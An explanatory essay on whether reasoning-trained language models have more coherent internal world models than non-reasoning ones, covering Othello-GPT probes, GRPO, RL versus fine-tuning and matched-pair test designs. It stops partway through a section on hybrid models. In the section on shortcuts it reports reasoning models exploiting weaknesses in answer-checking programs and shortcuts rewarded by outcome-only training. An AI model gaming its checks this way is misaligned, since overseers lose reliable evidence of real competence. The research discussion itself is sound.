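# Do reasoning models hold more coherent internal world models than non-reasoning models, and how can one test it?

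## What reasoning models, internal world models and coherence are

A reasoning model is a language model trained, in a separate stage, to write a long intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. Reasoning models solve harder problems in mathematics, programming and logic than earlier models. Some people infer that they also have more consistent internal representations of the world and rely less on shortcuts, which are rules that give right answers to familiar inputs without tracking the situation behind them. That may be true, the improvement may come from the trace itself, or both, since writing out intermediate steps can help a model reach right answers even if the underlying network has changed little.

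### From text to hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP) then transforms what has gathered at the current one. Both parts add their results to the incoming vector. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write x(t, l) for the vector at token t as it enters layer l, and in slightly simplified form the step from one layer to the next is:

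x(t, l+1) = x(t, l) + attention output + MLP output

These vectors are the model's hidden states. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) liken the running sum to an addressable memory, with different attention heads reading from and writing to different parts. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

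A model's fixed number of layers limits how many sequential steps of computation it can perform before it outputs a token. A result that is ready only in the top layer cannot reach the lower layers at later tokens unless the model writes it down and receives it back as input. A reasoning trace lets the model do this many times.

### How training makes a reasoning model

Developers first pretrain a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, so that it predicts each next token in a very large body of text. The result is a base model. Developers usually then tune it on examples of instructions and good replies, which produces an instruction-tuned model. Neither the base model nor the instruction-tuned model counts as a reasoning model.

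Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a correct final answer, whatever steps led to it. The Chinese company DeepSeek published one such procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek first took a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and trained it without any human-written reasoning. A program assigned the reward by simple rules. It compared the answer with the known one or ran the model's code, and it checked that the output followed a prescribed format.

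The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples a group of attempts at each problem, gives each attempt a reward r, and computes how far the attempt stands above or below its group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

It then shifts the weights so that the tokens of attempts with a positive A become more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose two attempts out of eight reach the right answer and get a reward of 1, while the other six get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so A is about +1.7 for the right attempts and −0.6 for the wrong ones. A right answer reached through muddled steps gets the same A as one reached through sound steps. The calculation doesn't use the model's hidden states either, so any improvement in its internal picture of the problem is a by-product of training for right answers.

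The first result, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, reasoned well, but its traces were hard to read and mixed languages. For DeepSeek-R1, the company therefore started with thousands of examples of readable, conversational thinking and added a reward for keeping to one language. It then had the model generate many candidate answers, kept the best, and fine-tuned the model on these and non-reasoning material, about 800,000 samples in all. A second round of reinforcement learning aimed to make the model helpful and harmless. The differences between a finished reasoning model and its base model can therefore come from much more than rewarding correct answers.

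Distillation is a way to train a reasoning model with less compute than reinforcement learning. A stronger model writes reasoning traces, and another model, usually a smaller one, learns to imitate them by ordinary next-token prediction. This training doesn't reward the second model for correct answers. The model may learn the reasoning method used in the traces, or mainly their style.

### What counts as an internal world model

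People use the term loosely, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition that an experimenter can test. Take a world in some state w. An observation function α turns the state into an input for the network, for instance a text, and the first part of the network, f, turns that input into hidden states. A person who knows the world can also describe w directly in some simplified form φ(w), as a floor plan describes a room. The hidden states contain a world model if a simple function g recovers the same description from them:

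g(f(α(w))) = φ(w)

The function g must be "simple", which in practice often means linear. Otherwise g could compute φ(w) itself, and the equation would show little more than that the input contained enough information. Two further conditions rule out trivial cases. The world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function recovers φ(w) from the raw input, and "emergent" only if no such function recovers it from the output.

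This definition is deliberately weak. It requires the network to represent the current state, but not to simulate how an action would change it. For reasoning models, a somewhat fuller definition is more useful, in which hidden states track both the state of a domain and its rules, and the model uses those hidden states when it answers.

A sufficiently clever decoder may extract information from a model's hidden states even if that information has no effect on what the model does. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right apparatus might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. On the mainstream philosophical accounts they summarise, a pattern of activity represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way that suits the task, and can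 misrepresent the feature.

Whether a model uses the information is thus a separate question, which requires an intervention to answer. The experimenter changes the hidden states during a run by adding or substituting a vector (a technique called steering), then checks whether the output changes as it would if the model used that information.

Coherence between answers is a property of behaviour, which makes it distinct from having an internal world model. A program could play perfect tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, an example Li and colleagues use in their paper on definitions. Its answers would all be consistent, but it would have no model of the game. A network may also track a state and use it to answer most questions but answer a few in some other way, so that its answers contradict each other.

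### Othello-GPT

Researchers have examined internal world models most closely in a small network called Othello-GPT. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board, the colours or the rules. In Othello, two players take turns to place discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The network received each game as a string of tokens and learned to predict the next one. Each token, such as C5 or D6, named one of the 60 squares where players can put a disc. The network had eight layers and hidden states of 512 numbers.

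After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was an illegal move in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorizing whole games cannot explain this, because another copy had an error rate of 0.02% after training on games without one of the four possible opening moves, which excluded a quarter of all possible games.

To test whether the network represents the board internally, they trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a hidden state as input and predict whether a given square is empty, black or white. Probes with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% of squares at the network's best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Probing needs this baseline, among other controls, because even random weights preserve some information about the moves. The error rates of linear probes never fell below 20%.

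The problem was how the discs were labelled. Nanda and colleagues found that the network encodes each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, and with those labels a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy. Part of that accuracy is easy to reach, because whether a square is occupied follows almost directly from the move list. A linear probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after the first attention step. Who owns each disc is harder to determine, because a disc may flip several times in a game.

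To test whether the network uses the board that the probe reads, Li and colleagues edited the hidden states in the middle and upper layers, in small repeated steps, until the probe's output showed a board with one square changed. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board and counted each wrong or missing move as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the average was 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got much the same effect by adding the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the hidden state at each layer, which cut the average from 2.72 errors to 0.10. The results on impossible boards are perhaps the most telling. These boards lie well outside the training games, and they show that the network can represent a false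 board and predict moves that fit it, as the philosophers' condition about misrepresentation requires.

The result holds across several architectures. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on the same data. With the full set of random games, all seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Their hidden states were also closely similar after a linear mapping aligned them. But when the models had to produce two moves in a row, error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%, more than accumulated single-move errors would explain.

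### World models built from local rules

Later work examined the computation that produces the board and the moves, and much of it looks like many local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron from earlier research that roughly follows the rule "if A4 was the last move, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's." The rule is often right, but it fails when the move at A4 captured discs in another direction and none in that row. Other parts of the network then have to correct the mistake.

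Singh and colleagues then searched for such rules automatically. For every MLP neuron, they fitted a decision tree, at most four questions deep, that predicted the neuron's activation from the squares of the board, the last move and the discs it had flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in 913 of 2,048 neurons. When they replaced well-fitted neurons with the output of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately, whereas deleting the neurons made its predictions much worse.

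In a more targeted test, they switched off the neurons whose rules marked a square as legal along one particular line, and measured how often the network's probability for that square fell below 1% of its former value. For squares outside the central 4×4 block, this happened in 7.7% of positions where the move was legal along that line and in 0.76% of positions where it was legal along a different one. The tenfold difference suggests that the rules describe what the neurons do, but 7.7% is low, which suggests that the network has other ways to reach the same move. More than half the neurons in layer 5 also fit no short rule.

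Othello-GPT could use many local rules to compute the board and still have a world model. The obvious way to compute an Othello board is to replay the game, updating the board after each move, but as Nanda and colleagues point out, that would take as many layers as the longest game has moves. A network with eight layers has to work out a position up to sixty moves deep mostly in parallel, and such a computation may well look like a collection of local checks, however accurate the resulting board is.

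Othello-GPT also seems to have rules that bypass its internal board. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer where the full board first became readable with the layer where the correct moves did. From about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes became readable first, and this happened more often as the board filled up. When few squares are empty, most of them are legal moves, so a cruder test may be enough to find them. But editing the internal board still changed the moves in these late positions, with 0.11 errors against 1.99 without the edit. The model therefore appears to use both the board and the rules that bypass it in parallel.

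*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) gives the clearest case of a network that represents the Othello board without using it to choose moves. A single-layer network picked legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could recover much of the board from it, but changing the represented board did not change its moves. In the eight-layer network, the probe recovered the board best from the last layers, but interventions there also had no effect, presumably because the middle layers had already determined the moves.

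World models and shortcuts therefore mix within one network, so it makes sense to ask how much of each there is and where. A world model may cover all or part of the state, and it may be more or less accurate. A version of Othello-GPT trained on about 140,000 expert games, instead of the 20 million random ones, predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and the best probe got 9.4% of its squares wrong. A world model may also drive most answers in one phase of a game and fewer in another. In their 2025 definition, Li and colleagues allow for this by treating the equation as an approximation, so a network that roughly satisfies it has a world model that explains part of its behaviour. They also speculate that the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems is a "local" world model, which operates in some domains but not others. For a reasoning model, the question is whether its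 training made the internal state more accurate, extended it to more situations, or gave it a larger share in producing the answers.

### Consistency and coherence

Representational consistency means that a model's hidden states represent the same situation in the same way however the input describes it, and represent different situations differently. The second condition is needed because a network that gave every situation the same representation would satisfy the first. Similarly, somebody with a mental map of a district will recognise that walking two blocks north and then one east from the station leads to the same corner as walking one block east and then two north, and will expect to find the same bakery there. Somebody who has learned each route as a list of turns may not notice.

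"The same representation" applies only to the part of the hidden state that encodes the situation. The rest may differ, since hidden states also encode the wording of the input and the position of each token. In Othello, different orders of moves can lead to the same board, and a consistent network would encode that board the same way after each of them. The choice of labels matters here too. The walkers arrive facing different ways, so the bakery is on the left for one and straight ahead for the other. Othello-GPT's "mine" and "yours" also swap colors every turn, so a tester who looked only for black and white would mistake a change of viewpoint for inconsistency.

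A model is coherent if everything it represents and everything it answers could be true together of one world. Coherence includes representational consistency but also covers the model's answers, which testers can check without examining its internals, for example by comparing how it continues different move lists that end in the same position. A coherent model can still be wrong. When the edited Othello-GPT predicted the legal moves for an impossible board, its hidden states and predicted moves were consistent with each other, but both were wrong about the game.

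Othello-GPT writes no reasoning trace, so any representation it has of the board must be in its hidden states. A reasoning model can write the position down and refer back to it, so its answers may be coherent because the written text is. To isolate what the weights contribute, experimenters use a no-trace condition, in which they require an answer or read the hidden states before the model writes any reasoning. They also need a comparable non-reasoning model, which is hard to find among the leading systems of 2026 because nearly all of them are reasoning models. Most of these systems' developers also keep the weights private, so outsiders cannot read the hidden states. Studies of internals therefore rely mostly on matched pairs of smaller open-weight models, in which a reasoning model and a non-reasoning model share the same base model. It is uncertain how far results from these pairs apply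 to the largest systems.

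## Why reasoning training might improve a world model, and why it might not

Training a model to reason could raise its scores in four ways. It could improve what the weights represent. It could leave the representations mostly unchanged and teach the model when to use them. It could teach the model to build a coherent picture in its written trace, with little change to its internal representations. Or it could teach the model better shortcuts, so that reasoning and non-reasoning models both answer without tracking the situation. More than one of these may be true of the same model, but they predict different results when an experimenter removes the trace.

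### Right answers may require a better world model

The case for an improved world model starts from pretraining. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, tends to favour general rules over memorised cases, because a rule needs fewer or smaller weights than a long list. Base models therefore learn some abstractions, but they also overfit, and they do worse on problems unlike their training text. Outcome-based reinforcement learning might then improve their world models in three steps:

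1. Many different traces lead to the same right answer, and all of them earn the same reward. The model has little reason to memorise any particular wording. What the successful traces share is the concept behind the solution, so training strengthens the concept.
2. Inconsistent beliefs lead to wrong answers. Suppose a model treats 91 as a prime number in some contexts and as 7 × 13 in others. Attempts that rely on 91 being prime will usually fail, and training makes them less likely.
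3. The same weights produce answers with and without a trace, so corrections made during reasoning should carry over to immediate answers. The model should then hallucinate less, meaning that it invents fewer facts, even when it doesn't reason first.

The main evidence offered for this argument is that reasoning models supposedly perform almost as well on unfamiliar problems as on familiar ones. If training had reinforced only particular reasoning traces, they should perform worse on the unfamiliar ones.

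Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove something close to the second step for GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. Let α be the probability that a sound trace ends in the right answer, β the same probability for an unsound trace, and p the share of traces that are sound. With large groups of attempts, the average advantage A is:

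sound traces: A = (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

unsound traces: A = −p(α − β) / σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is 0.3, α is 0.9 and β is 0.2, sound traces get about +1.0 on average and unsound ones about −0.4. Sound reasoning therefore becomes more common, even though the reward depends only on the final answer. However, the proof covers what the model writes, and there is no such proof for the third step of the argument, from better traces to better hidden states.

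A theorem about agents offers more general support. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives goals with up to n steps and achieves each of them at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. They prove that the agent's choices reveal the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most:

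√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 when n is 11 and 0.07 when n is 101.

The proof makes the agent choose between two goals. Suppose an action opens a door with probability P, and the agent has to perform it 100 times. Its first move commits it either to at most k openings or to more than k. A competent agent picks the more likely goal, so its choice switches when k is near 100P. If it switches at about 30, its choices encode a probability of about 0.3. The result requires goals with several steps. For agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover the probabilities, because the same policy can be optimal whatever the probabilities are.

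The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed rules, where the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent observes everything and chooses without randomness. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes these last two conditions, though the bound is looser for agents that choose at random.

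Text-trained reasoners do not clearly meet the remaining assumptions. The world that text describes has no fixed, finite list of states, and much reasoning training uses problems with one final answer rather than goals to reach by acting. It is also doubtful that these models are competent over many steps. In *Agent-Editing World Model*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that language agents on long tasks treated unsupported assumptions as facts, kept outdated plans despite contrary feedback and mistook partial progress for completion. A small closed domain such as a puzzle fits the assumptions better, and agents there may not need to be equally competent at every goal. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, yet the world model recovered from them became more accurate on average as they mastered longer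 goals.

Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't imply that a reasoning model has a better world model than an equally competent non-reasoning one. It concerns an agent's whole policy, which for a reasoning model includes the trace, and Richens and colleagues point out that they prove that a world model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem makes it plausible that better performance on long, varied tasks requires more knowledge of how the world works, but it doesn't show where a reasoning model stores that knowledge. If reasoning training improves the world model in the weights, a reasoning model should represent situations more accurately and answer more consistently than its matched non-reasoning model, even in the no-trace condition and on subjects that its reasoning training didn't cover.

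### How far reinforcement learning generalises

The title of *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) is a well-known slogan for the premise that reinforcement learning (RL) generalises almost without loss. The paper compares RL with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers, on two tasks whose rules changed between training and test. In a card game, the model had to combine four card values to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In street navigation, training used compass directions and the test used directions such as "left" and "right". In the text versions, RL raised success under the new rules from 11.5% to 15.0% in the card game, and the share of correct navigation steps from 80.8% to 91.8%. SFT lowered the same starting figures to 3.4% and 1.3%.

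The contrast is striking, but a 15% success rate is far from generalising without loss. The model also had help from a checking program, which commented on each attempt so that the model could revise it. Reinforcement learning improved performance in the card game under the new rules by 5.99 percentage points with up to ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 points with one round.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on mathematics improves performance on other tasks. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics, one with reinforcement learning and the other by imitating a larger model's traces. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on four mathematics benchmarks from 27.7 to 53.8, and imitation raised it to 49.8. On four benchmarks for non-reasoning tasks, such as following instructions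 and answering questions in conversation, the average rose from 45.7 to 53.2 after reinforcement learning but fell to 21.1 after imitation. *REASONING GYM* (2025) also reports broad transfer, with reinforcement learning on algorithmic puzzles improving a small model's algebra score by 29.1% and its geometry score by 22.3%.

The results look worse when the new subject calls for a different kind of reasoning. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from. Accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the subjects they were trained on and fell by 3.19 points in others. Seven of the 18 started from models already distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so their results show the effect of further reinforcement learning on a reasoning model. But Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained models on one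 subject at a time. Gains in mathematics carried over to programming and vice versa, but not to knowledge-intensive subjects such as law, finance and medicine.

The other half of the slogan, that imitation memorises, has also been disputed. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the collapse after imitation. They trained models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, with the commands up, down, left and right, then told them to answer with the numbers 1 to 4. Success soon fell to near zero. But when Lin and colleagues kept the new instructions and scored the answers by the old commands, the models did about as well as on the original task. They could still solve the puzzle but had learned to ignore instructions that never varied in training. A test score can therefore collapse while the model's grasp of the domain stays intact,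 so generalisation is a poor substitute for a direct test of the world model. Varying the command words during training largely fixed the problem, and with reasoning traces added, imitation matched or surpassed reinforcement learning on both instruction changes and harder puzzles.

Training length also matters. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base to imitate about 20,000 mathematical traces. After one pass through the data, several scores outside mathematics had barely improved or had fallen, much as in earlier studies. After eight passes, they had risen above the base model's, for example from 37.5% to 55.1% on a programming benchmark. Weaker base models gained little or nothing from the same traces and tended to copy their length.

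*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports perhaps the hardest result to reconcile with the argument. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on twelve benchmarks of general reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8. Training the model to imitate one correct trace per problem did worse, but imitation did about as well with some 138,000 traces, as many as reinforcement learning had generated. About 98,000 of those traces ended in wrong answers. If generalisation came mainly from penalising wrong answers, imitating them should have lowered the model's scores.

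Hou and colleagues found that larger training sets covered more of the rare methods of solving a problem, so the variety of traces may matter more than the reward. If so, the argument's first step still partly holds, because a model trained on many routes to an answer is less likely to memorise one. Training on the best mixture of traces beat reinforcement learning, but 90% of those traces came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so imitation may have passed on methods first learned that way.

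The premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. Reinforcement learning often generalises better than brief or narrow imitation, but mostly to tasks that need similar reasoning, and performance on other tasks sometimes gets worse. Most of these tests also let the model write out its reasoning, so they cannot show whether the weights represent the world any better.

### Training may teach a model when to use what it already has

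A base model may be able to solve a problem but do so only occasionally. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has a pass@1 of 5% but a pass@64 of 96%. Reinforcement learning could make success regular without giving the model any new understanding.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) applies this measure to several families and sizes of model. The trained models do better on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the base models catch up and often overtake them. The paper concludes that the base model already contains all the trained model's reasoning paths, and that training can remove some that worked. Similarly, the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which training on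 just ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning. Those examples can hardly have taught the model much mathematics, but they may have shown it how to set out its work.

Hidden states also provide some evidence. Huan and colleagues measured how far the average hidden state moved during training, along the two directions in which hidden states vary most. On mathematics, the average shift was 8.5 after reinforcement learning and 19.2 after imitation of traces. They interpret the smaller shift as a sign that reinforcement learning preserves useful general structure, but it is at least as consistent with reinforcement learning adding little to the representations. The measure is coarse, though, because a model could learn to track a chessboard far more accurately without moving its average hidden state far.

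Wen and colleagues object that pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses. They had another language model judge the reasoning traces, and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning beat its base model at every number of attempts they tried, up to 1,024. The objection is reasonable for benchmarks where answers are short and easy to guess, but the result depends on how well the judge spots flawed reasoning.

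The limit, if there is one, doesn't have to be permanent. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a procedure that finds problems near or beyond the base model's reach, adds guidance from a teacher, and then applies reinforcement learning. The procedure raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. The new reasoning patterns came partly from the teacher, so the result doesn't show that rewards alone would have produced them.

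The pass@k dispute doesn't settle what the hidden states contain, because a model could discover no new solutions and still represent familiar problems more accurately. A more direct test is whether reasoning models reuse mechanisms already present in their base models. If training mostly teaches a model when to use those mechanisms, probes should read the state of a problem about equally well from a reasoning model and its base model, and the reasoning model should use that information more often.

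### The coherence may lie in the trace

A reasoning model given a list of Othello moves could write out the board, apply one move, write out the new board and repeat. Its weights would have to encode the rules for a single move and a tendency to check the result. The final answer might be fully coherent even if the model had only a vague internal representation of the board when it first read the moves.

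Two experiments on Qwen3-14B-Base suggest how much the reasoning trace contributes. Ren and colleagues trained one copy on mathematical solutions with their long reasoning traces, and another on only the step-by-step summaries and answers from the same solutions. Huan and colleagues made a similar comparison, using solutions that a larger model wrote with its thinking mode on or off. The table gives scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

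| Experiment and benchmark | Base model | Trained without long traces | Trained with long traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, AIME 2024 | 14.7% | 17.0% | 66.0% |
| Ren and colleagues, GPQA Diamond | 44.1% | 48.3% | 63.3% |
| Huan and colleagues, AIME 2024 | 13.0% | 16.0% | 52.0% |
| Huan and colleagues, GPQA Diamond | 42.6% | 48.7% | 55.9% |

Nearly all of the improvement on the competition problems depends on the long traces. The difference is smaller on the science questions, where knowledge matters more.

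Ren and colleagues also trained a copy on traces from Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Its score rose to 41.7% on AIME 2024 and from 37.5% to 43.8% on the programming benchmark. The game contains no programming and very little mathematics beyond arithmetic, so the copy probably improved because it learned general habits, such as checking a result and going back after a mistake.

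These comparisons do not fully isolate the effect of the trace, because a model trained on long traces both learns from them and writes more of them during the test, and either could explain its advantage. Writing good traces also takes some internal competence, since a model that misapplied the rules of Othello would record wrong boards. The claim is only that a model can stay coherent when its weights encode just the single steps, because the text keeps track of the overall state. If so, most of the reasoning model's advantage in coherence should disappear in the no-trace condition, and a non-reasoning model should gain much of that advantage when given the reasoning model's trace.

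### Both kinds of model may rely on shortcuts

Reasoning and non-reasoning models share the same pretraining, so both can use any shortcuts the base model learned. The argument that reasoning training improves the world model depends on reinforcement learning removing these shortcuts, but a reward for right answers also reinforces any shortcut that produces them.

*ContextRL* (2026) gives an example from a physics question about two pairs of magnets. The model thought the first pair had a north pole facing a south pole, which would attract, but the picture showed two south poles, which repel. It still chose the right option, so an outcome reward would have reinforced the misreading along with the rest of the trace. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) lists memorised patterns, spurious correlations and surface cues among the shortcuts a model can learn to exploit under such rewards.

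GRPO reinforces a correct answer equally whether the reasoning behind it was sound or unsound, so it discourages unsound reasoning only when that reasoning fails more often. In the earlier example, unsound traces reached the right answer 20% of the time. If a good shortcut raised their success rate to 85%, against 90% for sound traces, the average advantage of sound traces under the formula from Wen and colleagues would fall from about +1.0 to +0.1, leaving little pressure to abandon the shortcut. If the shortcut succeeds more often than the model's attempts at sound reasoning, training favours the shortcut.

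Training also leaves some inconsistent beliefs uncorrected. If a model treats 91 as prime in every attempt at a problem and every attempt fails, each reward equals the group mean, so the attempts give GRPO no learning signal. The belief changes only if some attempts avoid it and succeed. When an attempt fails for another reason, training makes all of its tokens less likely, including those that state true beliefs.

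Several experiments suggest that this happens in practice:

- *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) reports that outcome-based reinforcement learning raised the answer accuracy of models that work with images and text, but not the share of answers that were both correct and supported by the reasoning. Correct answers with inconsistent reasoning became much more frequent.
- *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examines a small model after outcome-based training. Its scores were much lower when the reasoning had to be right as well as the answer, and they levelled off at around 64 attempts.
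- In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), reasoning models exploited weaknesses in the program that checked their answers when they should have worked out a general rule. They did so more often on complex tasks and when they used more computation to answer, and the experimenters could induce the behaviour through the training signal.

The first two results are hard to reconcile with the finding by Wen and colleagues that reinforcement learning improves the soundness of traces. The studies used different models, problems and methods of judging soundness, and the formula allows either outcome, depending on how well shortcuts work on the training problems. Training on harder problems with answers that are difficult to guess should favour sound reasoning.

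A flawed trace is also limited evidence about a model's hidden states, because the model could track the situation correctly and describe it badly. If reasoning and non-reasoning models both rely on shortcuts, their answers should become inconsistent, with or without a trace, when a tester keeps the rules of a problem the same but removes the familiar patterns that shortcuts exploit.

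## Choosing the models and conditions to compare

Models differ in many ways besides reasoning training. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Furuya and Tanimura (2026) compare Qwen3-0.6B, a reasoning model with 0.6 billion weights, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model with 8 billion. They measured how much the hidden states changed from one token to the next. In the reasoning model, the changes were larger for right answers than for wrong ones, mostly near the end of the response. The non-reasoning model showed little difference. Reasoning training could explain the contrast, but so could size, architecture or pretraining text. Their larger evaluation used five reasoning models and two non-reasoning ones, but no reasoning model shared a base model with a non-reasoning one.

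### Matched pairs

A matched pair rules out most of these alternatives, because both models start from the same weights. Alibaba made the reasoning model QwQ-32B from its base model Qwen2.5-32B, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made another, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, from the same base model by distillation from DeepSeek-R1. Experimenters can compare either reasoning model with Qwen2.5-32B or with its instruction-tuned version, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

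The largest comparison of this kind comes from Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*. They ran six pairs on 1,500 problems: 500 from programming contests, 500 in mathematics and 500 in Boolean satisfiability, where the task is to decide whether variables can be set to true or false so that every condition holds. From the results of 32 models, they estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty b for each problem, using the formula:

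P(model solves problem) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The table gives the difference in θ between the reasoning model and its non-reasoning counterpart.

| Reasoning model | Non-reasoning model | Reasoning training | Code | Mathematics | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Distillation | +2.29 | −0.02 | +0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Distillation | +3.18 | −0.13 | +0.49 |
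| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Distillation | +2.53 | −0.38 | +0.85 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Distillation | +3.90 | +0.95 | +0.72 |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | +2.71 | −0.17 | +0.90 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | Phi-4 | Distillation | +2.40 | +0.94 | +1.05 |

A difference of 2.53 means that if Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct solves a programming problem in 10% of attempts, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B should solve it in about 58%. Models with the same base model can therefore perform very differently, and a difference in their hidden states could simply reflect whether they solved the problem. Comparing the models separately on right and wrong answers would help with this. The mathematics scale also needs some caution, since it ranks Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro below Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, probably more because of the format or length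 of the answers than because of ability.

Model names can be misleading when choosing pairs. *Topology of Reasoning* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) lists Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, as the base model of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The pair in the table uses the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct instead, so some of the difference between the two models may come from the mathematical specialisation.

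It also matters whether the non-reasoning model is the base model or an instruction-tuned one. A comparison with the base model reflects everything that changed after pretraining, including how well the model follows instructions and formats an answer. Comparing with an instruction-tuned model removes much of that difference, but that model has had training that the reasoning model may have lacked. If a reasoning model represents a problem better than its base model but no better than the instruction-tuned version, the improvement isn't specific to reasoning training. It therefore makes sense to test all three.

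### Reinforcement learning and distillation

Experimenters should test distilled models separately from models trained by reinforcement learning. A distilled model that tracks the state of a problem better than its base model may have learned the necessary facts or methods from its teacher, so the result wouldn't support the argument that rewards for right answers remove inconsistent beliefs. A lack of improvement wouldn't refute it either.

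Averaging over models trained with reinforcement learning and models fine-tuned on reasoning traces could also hide opposite effects. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) concludes from graphs of mathematical reasoning that reinforcement learning concentrates reasoning functions, while fine-tuning spreads them out.

None of the six reasoning models in the table was trained with reinforcement learning alone. Five are distilled, and QwQ-32B combines two kinds of training. Comparing QwQ-32B with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because two companies trained them on different data. A cleaner design is to train several copies of one base model on the same problems by different methods, as Huan and colleagues did with Qwen3-14B-Base. Training another copy by imitation and then by reinforcement learning would show what each stage adds.

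### Hybrid models

Some models, such as those in the Qwen3 family, have a switch that turns the reasoning trace on or off. Because both modes use the same weights, comparing them shows what the trace contributes once training is over, but not what training did to the weights.

A hybrid model becomes more useful when the comparison includes its base model. For any measure of coherence, the total improvement splits into two parts:

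on − base = (off − base) + (on − off)

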